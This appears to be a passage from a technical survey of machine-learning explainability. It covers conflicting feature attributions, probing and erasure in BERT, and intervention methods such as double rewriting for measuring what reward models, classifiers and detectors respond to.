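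In a further experiment that used identical training data for each comparison, two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an agreement of only 0.37. Thackshanaramana considers this the central result, arguing that it rules out variation in training. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, which the study used, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. If so, their perfect agreement was automatic and does not show how much training usually varies.

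The comparison that included neural networks is more informative here:

| Pair of models | Average ρ | Share of pairs with ρ below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Network and linear | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Networks agreed with each other only slightly more than with other kinds of model. A rough formula from measurement theory puts the ceiling on agreement between a network and a linear model at √(0.55 × 0.83) = 0.68. Instability alone could therefore explain much of the gap between the observed 0.51 and perfect agreement at 1, especially because these are rankings for single predictions.

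Thackshanaramana attributes the remaining gap to interactions between features. A feature's SHAP contribution can depend on the values of the other features in a tree-based model, but not in a linear one. According to a theorem in the paper, the gap between tree-based and linear models disappears if the true relation has no interactions. That seems too strong, because a curved relation with a single feature can also cause a gap. If both cold and hot rooms are uncomfortable, a linear model of comfort may give temperature no weight while a tree-based model ranks it first.

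### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an example and its average output for a set of baseline examples. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

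Under the theorem, no rule based only on feature contributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood of interest, and the class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and SHAP gives the right answer for them.

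Suppose two models score texts by sentence length alone. Both give 0.3 to a baseline text with 10 words per sentence and 0.6 to a second text with 20, so sentence length contributes 0.3 in both models. In one model, the score rises steadily with sentence length. In the other, it rises to 0.9 at 15 words per sentence and then falls, passing 0.6 at 20. Adding a word to the second text therefore raises its score in the first model and lowers it in the other.

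The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a class can represent, including some that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

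SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise the theorem as a proof that the two can't coexist. The theorem concerns contributions to single predictions, so it doesn't directly apply to a ranking averaged over a whole dataset.

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem does apply to such rankings. They prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful (match the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (order every pair of features) at once. If two features are interchangeable, some good models rank the first higher and others rank the second higher, so a ranking that stays the same for all of them must contradict some of them. The solution is to give up completeness and report the two features as tied, which averaging over many retrained models approximates.

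*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. When the two rankings disagree, another option is therefore to rank correlated hand-crafted features, such as sentence length and its near-copies, as one item.

### Whether the explanations fail or only the comparison

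Some researchers take this as a reason to stop explaining black boxes after the fact, at least when the stakes are high. Rudin's argument for using interpretable models from the start fits the evidence from practitioners, because if people choose between conflicting explanations by habit, they can easily accept a wrong one. An interpretable model shows what the deployed model computes, but it does not remove the Rashomon effect. The two single-feature models of text difficulty are fully interpretable, yet they rank the features in opposite orders.

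Others think the explanations themselves are fine. Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, and Thackshanaramana calls both of the conflicting explanations in the COMPAS data mathematically correct. On this view, the mistake is to treat one model's ranking as if it described another model or the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) adds that users often can't tell which method answers their question.

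The second view is right about a ranking with a clearly defined measure, but rankings often lack one. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) argues that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation and that many methods have settings with no stated meaning. In its survey, researchers mentioned feature attribution 24 times, referring to 16 different methods. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even a correct Shapley value can be useless for someone's purpose.

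How to handle a disagreement therefore depends on the question. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to reject a loan, and an equally accurate forest would have rejected it based on different features. The forest is irrelevant if the applicant asks why the bank's model rejected the loan, but if the bank wants to know which features predict default, the forest is important evidence that the data don't settle that question.

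For the second kind of question, Thackshanaramana proposes a score that averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same prediction. When four models' score was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. The study calibrated and tested these thresholds on the same datasets, so they may work less well on other datasets. It suggests sending cases with low scores to human review. That is a reasonable precaution for the decision, but a low score doesn't mean the deployed model's own explanation is false.

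Drawing conclusions about the world from a model requires further assumptions. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) argues that explanations need causal assumptions to be reliable. Even if every good model relied on sentence length, for example, shortening a text's sentences might not make it easier to read.

*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations visually, adopts the argument that disagreements give insight into a model. That seems reasonable once the simpler causes have been ruled out. A stable disagreement between two accurate models that received the same features points to specific features and examples worth examining.

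### What agreement fails to prove

Two models can have the same feature ranking but combine the features differently. Suppose one bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and a long credit history, and another approves it if the applicant has either. If all four combinations are equally common, the banks disagree about half of the applicants, even though the two features are equally important in both models by every applicable measure in the earlier comparison.

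Two models can also rank features identically but respond to a feature in opposite directions. For unrelated features a and b with equal variance, the outputs 2a + b and 2a − b give identical rankings by absolute weight, R², permutation importance and average absolute SHAP value. But raising b raises the first output and lowers the second. Both models could be fairly accurate if a mostly determines the true label.

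Agreement between R² rankings is even weaker evidence, since any two accurate networks will tend to reproduce the ranking for the true labels. Comparing the models' scores within each class, and plotting those scores against each feature, would reveal many of the differences that a shared ranking does not show. For the two banks, it would be enough to look at applicants with a high income or a long credit history, but not both.

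## Swapping features between models and reading them from inside the network

When a network beats a classical model, its features may carry more information, or its classifier may make better use of the same information. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the classical model the network's learned features, giving the network the hand-crafted ones, and checking whether accuracy depends on the features or the classifier.

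Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues did this for translationese, using the 108 hand-crafted features from the 2021 study. Their data were about 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originals and half translations from Spanish.

### Accuracy follows the features

The researchers first fine-tuned BERT, meaning they trained the already trained network further on this task. Just before its final step, BERT represents each paragraph as 768 numbers, which they used as the input to a linear SVM. The reverse swap required more work because BERT's input is a sequence of words. Two extra layers turned the 108 feature values into a sequence of 80 artificial "words", and the researchers trained a BERT with random starting weights to classify them.

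| Classifier | Hand-crafted features | BERT's learned features |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 73.2% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 72.8% | 92.2% |

Changing the features moves accuracy by about 19 percentage points, while changing the classifier moves it by less than half a point.

Two other classifiers did no better with the hand-crafted features. BERT's final linear layer on its own reached 72.0%, and gradient boosting reached 72.3%. Gradient boosting can represent curves and interactions, so the SVM's linear form probably did not limit its accuracy on these texts. The 108 features seem to lack information that BERT gets from the words.

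The 92.0% for the SVM with BERT's features is less informative. BERT's final step, like a linear SVM, computes a weighted sum of these 768 numbers, and fine-tuning had already shaped them so that such a sum would separate the classes. The SVM was therefore almost certain to do well. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0% when the researchers compressed the 768 numbers to 108, to match the number of hand-crafted features. But even one number would be enough, since an SVM that received only BERT's logit could match BERT's 92.2%. This half of the swap shows that BERT has largely separated the classes before its final step, but not which properties of the text it uses to do so.

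BERT's result with hand-crafted features also depends on design details. With a single artificial word instead of 80, accuracy averaged 57% and varied widely between runs. With 80 words and BERT's pretrained weights, accuracy was 68.0%. If the researchers had tried only one of these versions, the hand-crafted features would have looked worse than they are.

### Does BERT learn the hand-crafted features anyway?

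Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues also trained a BERT with random starting weights to predict the 108 feature values from the text. They then added a new classifier on top to classify paragraphs, and either froze the BERT's weights and trained only the new classifier or fine-tuned the whole network.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict the features, then frozen, with a linear layer on top | 59.6% |
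| The same frozen network with an SVM on top | 74.9% |
| Trained to predict the features, then fine-tuned | 89.3% |
| Trained only to classify, from random weights | 89.3% |
| Pretrained on a large amount of text, then fine-tuned | 92.2% |

The first two rows use the same frozen network with a linear classifier on top, so the 15-point gap probably comes from how well each classifier was trained. The researchers conclude that the frozen network had encoded the features well enough and that the linear layer made poor use of them. This seems right, since the SVM did about as well as it had with the features themselves. The gap is an exception to the main result, because here the choice of classifier mattered a great deal.

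The frozen network's average squared error in predicting the features was only 0.0041, but an R² for each feature would be a better check. If a feature barely varies, always guessing its average also gives a small error.

The final accuracy was 89.3% whether or not BERT learned the hand-crafted features first. This may be because the features are a subset of what BERT learns anyway, or because fine-tuning discards them. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues mention both explanations and favour the first.

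Their evidence comes from scoring how much each word of a sample paragraph contributed to the classification. After training, the scores were similar whether or not the network had first learned the hand-crafted features. The pattern settled early and changed little in the network that had learned them, while in the other network some words switched during training from counting towards a class to counting against it. The researchers think the features gave the network a useful starting point.

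This is weak evidence for a subset. Similar scores at the end of training fit both explanations, and the researchers write that fine-tuning "dissolves" what the network had learned about the features. The pattern might also settle early after any pretraining on the same paragraphs, because the network would already have been trained on their vocabulary. A good control would be to pretrain another BERT to predict irrelevant quantities, such as how often each letter occurs. If it also settled early and reached 89.3%, the experiment would provide no evidence about the traditional features.

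Two further tests would address the question more directly. Researchers could check whether the activations of the BERT trained only to classify can predict each hand-crafted feature. They could also add the hand-crafted features to BERT's learned ones and see whether accuracy rises. If it doesn't, the hand-crafted features contain little useful information that BERT's features lack, although BERT may get that information from other properties of the text.

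### Place names among the strongest cues

The scores for individual words came from Integrated Gradients. For each input value xᵢ, the method computes

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's score, x is the actual input and x′ is a neutral reference input. The integral is the score's average sensitivity to xᵢ as the input moves in a straight line from x′ (α = 0) to x (α = 1). Suppose F = x₁ × x₂ and the input moves from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The sensitivity to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The sensitivity to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the full change in the score. BERT represents each token as a list of numbers. The researchers used a blank filler token as the reference and averaged the attributions over each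 token's numbers.

They then averaged the scores for each token over the test set. The strongest cues for a translation from Spanish included "nicaragua", "bilbao" and "colombia". In the BERT that had first learned the hand-crafted features, they included "spanien" and "barcelona". "Stuttgart" and the ending "-wald", which is common in German place names, were cues for an original text. These cues reflect the topics under discussion rather than how translators write.

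Punctuation also ranked high. A bullet point counted as evidence that a text was an original, and a semicolon that it was a translation. Both may be accidents of the dataset, but Spanish writers may also join clauses with semicolons more often than German writers do, and translators may have kept them.

Averaging per token ignores how often each token occurs, so a name that appears in only a few paragraphs can rank above a common word. The list therefore doesn't show how much of BERT's accuracy depends on place names.

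*Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) measured this on the same German texts. The researchers used a program to find names and replace each with a tag for a place, person or organisation. BERT's accuracy was 92% when trained and tested on ordinary text, 90% when trained on ordinary text and tested on masked text, and 89% when trained and tested on masked text. Most of its 19-point advantage over the hand-crafted features therefore remains without the names that the program found.

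However, the program missed 58% of the names in a hand-labelled sample, and 35% of the words it flagged were not names. The masked text still contained some place names, including "alpen" (the Alps), which remained among the strongest cues for an original. It also lacked some ordinary words, so the true effect of names could be larger or smaller than 3 points. A network trained without names can also compensate with other cues, so the 3-point drop reflects only what names add to those cues.

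In the masked text, the strongest cues that a passage was translated were mainly verbs in the past tense typical of written German, such as "besuchte" ("visited"). In speech, Germans more often use a different past tense. Translators of parliamentary speeches may have preferred the written form, so the share of verbs in that tense looks like a promising hand-crafted feature.

Borah and colleagues also replaced every word with its part-of-speech tag. A smaller BERT trained on the tags alone reached 78%, about 5 points more than the SVM with 108 features. Topic words can't explain this result, because the network's input contained no words. Its strongest cues included postpositions for translations and adverbs for originals. Adverbs, adpositions and determiners were also among the leading features in the 2021 regressions, so a network trained only on tags, at least, seems to respond to similar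 features.

To estimate the effect of topics in general, the researchers sorted the paragraphs into topics automatically, without using the true labels. They then computed the share of paragraphs that belong to the majority class of their topic. If one topic has 75 translations and 25 originals, and another has 45 translations and 55 originals, the share is (75 + 55)/200 = 0.65. The highest share they found was 0.62, with 207 topics. They call this a "topic floor" and recommend using it as the baseline instead of 0.5.

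Part of that 0.62 is chance, because each topic would have a slight majority of one class even if topics had nothing to do with translation. With 207 equally large topics, the expected majority share would be about 0.53. Borah and colleagues also treat 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the class. That claim seems too strong, since a classifier can use finer cues than 207 broad topics, including individual city names.

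### Probes read features from activations

A probe is a small model that learns to read a feature from a network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units output for a given input. For a feature with continuous values, it can be a linear regression. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, used

feature = v · activations + error

This reverses the per-feature regressions, which predict the network's output from the feature. The vector v has one weight per activation and points in the direction that increases the predicted feature fastest.

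One of their networks detects tumours in images of breast tissue. For 300 images, they computed the area of the cell nuclei and three measures of nuclear texture: contrast, uniformity and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. When they kept only each filter's highest activation across the image, R² ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 in the network's first layer and from 0.60 to 0.70 in the last layer they tested. Even the first layer has 64 such activations, and adjusting for that number reduces the R² for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04. Later layers have more activations than there were images, so it is essential to test the probe on new images.

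Label confounding affects probes too. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Graziani and colleagues used probes to predict the length of a digit's outline and how elongated the digit is, each with an R² of 0.91. But the two probes' directions were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite. Ones are more elongated than zeros and have shorter outlines, so the network may encode little more than how much a digit looks like a one, and a probe could predict both features from that. Fitting the probe within each class would test this explanation.

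A probe's high accuracy can also mean little without a baseline. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, probed networks that translate or predict text. The probe on the translation network identified French parts of speech with 93.2% accuracy, but always choosing each word's most common part of speech gave 92.8%.

Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature. To estimate a feature's influence, Graziani and colleagues computed how the output changes when the activations move slightly in the direction v:

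sensitivity = v · ∂F/∂activations

They scored each feature by multiplying the probe's R² by the average sensitivity, dividing by the standard deviation of the sensitivity, and rescaling so that the score largest in magnitude was 1 or −1. Texture correlation scored −1 and nuclear area only 0.10, although the probe's R² in the last tested layer was similar for both (0.64 and 0.60). A weakness of this score is that dividing by the standard deviation could rank a feature with a tiny but very consistent effect above one with a large but variable effect.

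### Erasing a feature from the network

A more direct test is to remove the feature from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property and then removed the direction it used. For a single direction w, the new activations are

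h′ = h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] × w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum becomes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and it will be 0 for every other input. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so the researchers kept training and removing probes until a new one did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

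The researchers erased each property from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still gave the correct word at each position in a text. Before erasure it was right 94% of the time, which is so high because the input included those words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing the property | After removing random directions |
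|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a readable property that the rest of the network doesn't need. The probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's original training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

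Parts of speech clearly matter, because erasing them did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. Grammatical relations are harder to judge, because erasing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.085 with the property's importance for predicting words. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated. But with six properties, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that probe accuracy can be misleading.

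Erasing a property can also remove properties correlated with it. To check for this, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its last step. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that erasure assumes researchers can remove a property's information precisely. It contrasts erasure with activation patching, which copies activations between an input that has the property and one that lacks it, then tests whether the transferred information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

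Erasure would also help answer the open question about translationese. Researchers could find the direction that tracks the share of adverbs within each class, remove it from BERT's activations, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random directions. A clearly larger loss for the adverb direction would suggest that BERT uses adverbs or something closely tied to them.

### Bringing the network's information into a classical model

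If a network's advantage comes from its features, people may be able to find out what those features capture and add it to the classical model. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) tried this with models that classify French-language Belgian articles as news or opinion. A logistic regression on 19 hand-crafted features had an accuracy of 88.9%. CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, had an accuracy of 93.1% to 96.6%, depending on the random seed.

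The researchers scored the words in 1,000 articles by how much they contributed to CamemBERT's predictions. The scores varied a lot between equally accurate copies of the network, with an average correlation of only about 0.13 for one short text. So the researchers used ten copies and kept the words that ranked in the top 100 for at least five of them. After reading the top words for each class, they defined nine new features, including the share of verbs that introduce quotations, the share of discourse markers such as "in short", and how concrete the words are.

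On 1,000 test articles from the same broadcaster, the nine features raised the logistic regression's accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not significant. On 1,000 articles from the newspaper *Le Soir*, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.6%. Bogaert and colleagues report this gain as significant, but their variance formula leaves out a factor of two. Correcting it lowers the test statistic from 2.9 to 2.1, still just above the significance threshold of 1.96.

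*Le Soir* is also the fairer test of the new features, because the researchers had found them by studying CamemBERT's predictions on the broadcaster's test articles. The best CamemBERT reached 90.5% on *Le Soir*, so the nine features closed a little over a quarter of the gap. Nine features suggested by a linguist might have done as well, and comparing the two sets would show whether the network's explanations helped.

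A simpler option is to add the network's output to the human-designed features. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) does this with a random forest that uses stylistic features to detect AI-generated text. The forest was trained on legal documents, tweets and encyclopedia articles, then tested on news and reviews. On English texts its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Adding the probabilities from a neural network raised the score to 0.89. On Spanish texts it rose from 0.53 to 0.87.

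The importance of the features shifted accordingly. The researchers shuffled one group of features at a time and averaged the loss in F1 over both languages and two tasks, detecting AI text and identifying which of six AI models wrote it. Shuffling the probabilities lowered F1 by 0.299, compared with 0.035 for the measures of lexical diversity, such as the type-token ratio, and 0.016 for the original linguistic features.

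The network may still use style despite this shift, because its probabilities are already predictions of the true label and can include any stylistic information that helped it make them. But the stylistic features added little to those probabilities. In a replication of an earlier system, the network alone scored 0.887 on English detection in a single run, while a forest with both its probabilities and the linguistic features averaged 0.875 over three runs.

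The neural network's input was a set of measurements from other language models, such as how predictable each word was, rather than the words themselves. In another experiment, Skurla and colleagues left out the neural network and summarised these measurements by their mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation. A random forest using these summaries, data on word frequency and grammar, and the linguistic features scored 0.84 on English detection and 0.88 on Spanish. A few statistics that people can define and compute therefore provided most of the improvement that had seemed to depend on the network's probabilities.

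## Changing a feature and measuring the change in output

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to change the feature in the input and see whether the output changes. This is called an intervention. Regressions and surrogate models compare different texts or images, which usually differ in many ways. An intervention compares two versions of the same text or image, so if only the feature differs between them, it must explain any difference in output. Erasing a feature from a network's activations is also an intervention, but it changes the network's internal numbers instead of its input.

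The average effect of a feature is the mean difference between the two versions:

average effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ with the feature high) − f(xᵢ with the feature low)]

Here f is the network's output score and n is the number of inputs. Suppose a network gives every text a difficulty score of 0.2, then adds 0.5 if the text has rare words and 0.1 if it has long sentences. We run it on 200 texts:

| Sentences | Rare words | Texts | Score |
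|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Yes | 80 | 0.8 |
| Long | No | 20 | 0.3 |
| Short | Yes | 20 | 0.7 |
| Short | No | 80 | 0.2 |

Texts with long sentences have an average score of 0.70 and texts with short sentences 0.30, so the correlational estimate of the effect is 0.40. But shortening the sentences in any of the long-sentence texts lowers its score by only 0.10. The other 0.30 comes from rare words, which raise the score by 0.50 and are 60 percentage points more common in the texts with long sentences (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30).

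The two estimates agree if the groups don't differ in anything else that affects the score. Otherwise, the correlational estimate can be too high or too low.

A network can use a feature even if changing that feature has an average effect of zero. Lengthening sentences, for example, might raise the scores of half the texts and lower the scores of the other half by the same amount. Plotting the difference for each text would reveal this.

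### Few features change alone

Making a skin lesion less symmetric would require repainting much of it, which would also change its area, colour and border. Reimers and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to do this. Each has different side effects, so the measured change in output depends on the edit chosen. They argue that the conditional dependence test has an advantage because it needs no edits, although overlapping features can mislead that test too.

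Text features are just as entangled. Splitting long sentences adds full stops and removes conjunctions, and a network might respond to either.

An edited input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. A useful control is an edit of similar size that leaves the feature unchanged, such as a paraphrase with the same average sentence length.

Language models can make the edits quickly, but they tend to change more than instructed. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) measured 14 features of style and found that AI editing mainly affected lexical density, the share of content words. If a language model makes a text more polite and the classifier's score drops, the change in lexical density could be the cause.

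### Restaurant reviews edited by people

People can make these edits more carefully. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect of a text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

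The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict a review's star rating and measured how much its prediction changed between versions of the review. The workers' ratings show how much the same changes affected people.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's prediction (stars) | Effect on people's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
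| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The four aspects rank in the same order by size of effect for BERT as for people, and Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. However, service affects BERT's prediction about 45% more than it affects people's ratings, and ambiance about 37% more. One possible reason is that good service often accompanies good food, so BERT may have learned to treat praise for the service as a sign of a good meal.

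The edits can also be used to check methods that estimate effects without editing reviews. The simplest is a correlational estimate, such as the difference between BERT's average prediction for reviews that praise the food and its average for reviews that criticise it. Another trains a surrogate model on the four aspects and changes one aspect in the surrogate's input. A third looks for a different review that already has the desired combination of aspects and compares BERT's predictions for the two reviews.

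The surrogate came closer to the measured effects than the correlational estimate did. The matched review did best overall, beating most of the more elaborate methods, including some that need access to the network's weights. But Abraham and colleagues scored every method on individual reviews, and the correlational estimate is the same for every review, so it would have made errors even if it had got the average effect right.

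### Why rewriting twice cancels errors

Language models are much cheaper than human editors. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have a language model rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses instead of sorting them into classes. The same test applies because a reward, like a logit, is a single number, which researchers can compare between two versions of a response to the same prompt without needing true labels. Since rewards have no natural unit, *RATE* reports effects in standard deviations.

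One of their examples shows how a single rewrite can mislead. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's output, which it presumably shouldn't. One review started with a vowel, was full of typos and got a reward of −7.6. The language model rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seemed to lower the reward by 2 points.

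The researchers then had the language model rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The reward stayed at −5.6. Neither rewritten version has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

The general argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let b be the reward without the feature, e the effect of the feature and s the effect of the rewriter's unwanted changes:

- Original, with the feature: b + e
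- First rewrite, without the feature: b + s
- Second rewrite, with the feature again: b + e + s

The original minus the first rewrite is e − s, which mixes the two effects. The second rewrite minus the first is e.

Rewriting twice works under two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes must be the same on average in both directions. If the rewriter adds bullet points when it lengthens a response and leaves them out when it shortens one, the bullet points will count as part of the effect of length. Second, the reward must be a simple sum, so that e is the same with or without the unwanted changes. If length matters more in a response full of typos, rewriting twice measures its effect only in responses without typos.

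To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The correlational and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

They also tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Review length should hardly affect its predictions. The researchers deliberately created label confounding by selecting about 9,000 reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the most extreme selection, every long review was positive and every short one negative. The correlational estimate of the effect of length changed greatly with the selection. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout.

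### Reward models and language-model judges

The choice of estimate also matters for reward models that developers use. Reber and colleagues tested several leading ones and found that the correlational estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for positive sentiment. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of correlational evaluation. One of the models was designed to reduce another's biases, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

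In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting on four other reward models, with 100 questions for each of five features. The models preferred the wordier version of a response 60.1% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from no preference. That fits the finding that length matters less than correlations suggest.

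Changing a feature shows what a model responds to, but judging whether the response is a fault requires comparing it with people's choices. The models preferred responses formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half. Three language models also tested as judges of responses chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

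Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated each feature with people's choices, both in ordinary training data and in the edited pairs. The correlations were similar for length, flattery and vagueness. In the edited pairs, the correlation was considerably higher for lists and lower for jargon. One explanation they offer is that people notice a feature more when little else differs.

Interventions can also test explanations that a language model proposes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o compare a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and suggest what the reward model had rewarded. The researchers then added each suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the suggested features both raised the reward when added and lowered it when removed. When the researchers trained smaller language models on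 the results of such tests, the share rose to between 38% and 48%.

Requiring both tests protects against a rewriter that improves every text it rewrites, since such a rewriter would raise the reward in both. But this requirement can also reject features that matter. Suppose a feature raises the reward by 1 point and the rewriter's polishing raises it by 2. Adding the feature raises the reward by 3 points, but removing it also raises the reward, by 1 point, so the feature fails the removal test. Rewriting twice would have given the correct effect of 1 point.

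Automatic checks can catch the worst rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens or reformats responses to test whether a reward model relies on length or formatting. It discards versions that share too few words with the original and, for some subjects, versions that change the numbers. Neither check would detect a change in tone.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Research on detectors of AI-written text still relies heavily on correlation. *Style as a Confound* (2026) studied how detectors' outputs for academic texts by non-native English speakers relate to linguistic features and professional editing. It warns that these associations don't show that any single feature causes a detector's output, and calls for tests that change the language in controlled ways.

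*StoryScope* (2026) edited stories to test its detector, which identifies AI-written fiction by narrative features, such as how explicitly a story states its theme. The researchers had Gemini remove clichés, overwrought prose and other stylistic habits of AI from 278 of its own stories. The F1 score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the detector depends little on these habits. The result also suggests that the edits left the narrative largely intact.

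Double rewriting may work poorly for detectors because a language model writes both versions being compared. If a detector gives nearly the maximum score to anything a language model has rewritten, the two scores will be nearly equal, even for a feature that strongly affects the scores of human texts. Human edits therefore seem safer for testing detectors.

### Graded changes to images

Some image-editing models have a setting for how strongly they follow an instruction. Penzel and Denzler varied this setting to change a feature step by step, for example from light to dark fur. Their score is essentially the average size of the change in output per step, whether up or down. If the outputs at five settings are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each step changes the output by 0.4, but comparing only the first and last outputs would show no change. To test whether random fluctuation could explain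 the score, they shuffled the outputs among the settings 10,000 times and recomputed the score each time.

They first tried the method on networks with known biases. One network learned to tell cats from dogs using only dark cats and light dogs, another using only light cats and dark dogs, and a third using the usual mixture. The first was right on 94% of new images with the same colours but only 46% of those with the colours reversed.

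As the editor darkened a dog's fur in one photograph, the predicted class changed for the two biased networks but not for the unbiased one. However, the scores were similar, about 0.011 for the biased networks and 0.010 for the unbiased one. The score does not measure whether the output crosses the threshold between the classes, so a plot of the outputs is more informative. Changing the background brightness gave a score of at most 0.0006, but the effect was still statistically significant for all three networks.

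The effect can also vary during training. In networks that learned to tell young faces from old ones, sensitivity to grey hair in one photograph rose and fell repeatedly. In the example that Penzel and Denzler show in detail, the networks classified the original photograph correctly the whole time.

Coloured patches next to skin lesions are easier to change on their own, since researchers can paste them in without altering the lesion. Penzel and Denzler trained some networks on images in which half of the harmless moles had patches, and others on images without patches. They then pasted patches into ten melanoma images.

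| Network design | Score if trained with patches | Score if trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0052 | 0.00001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

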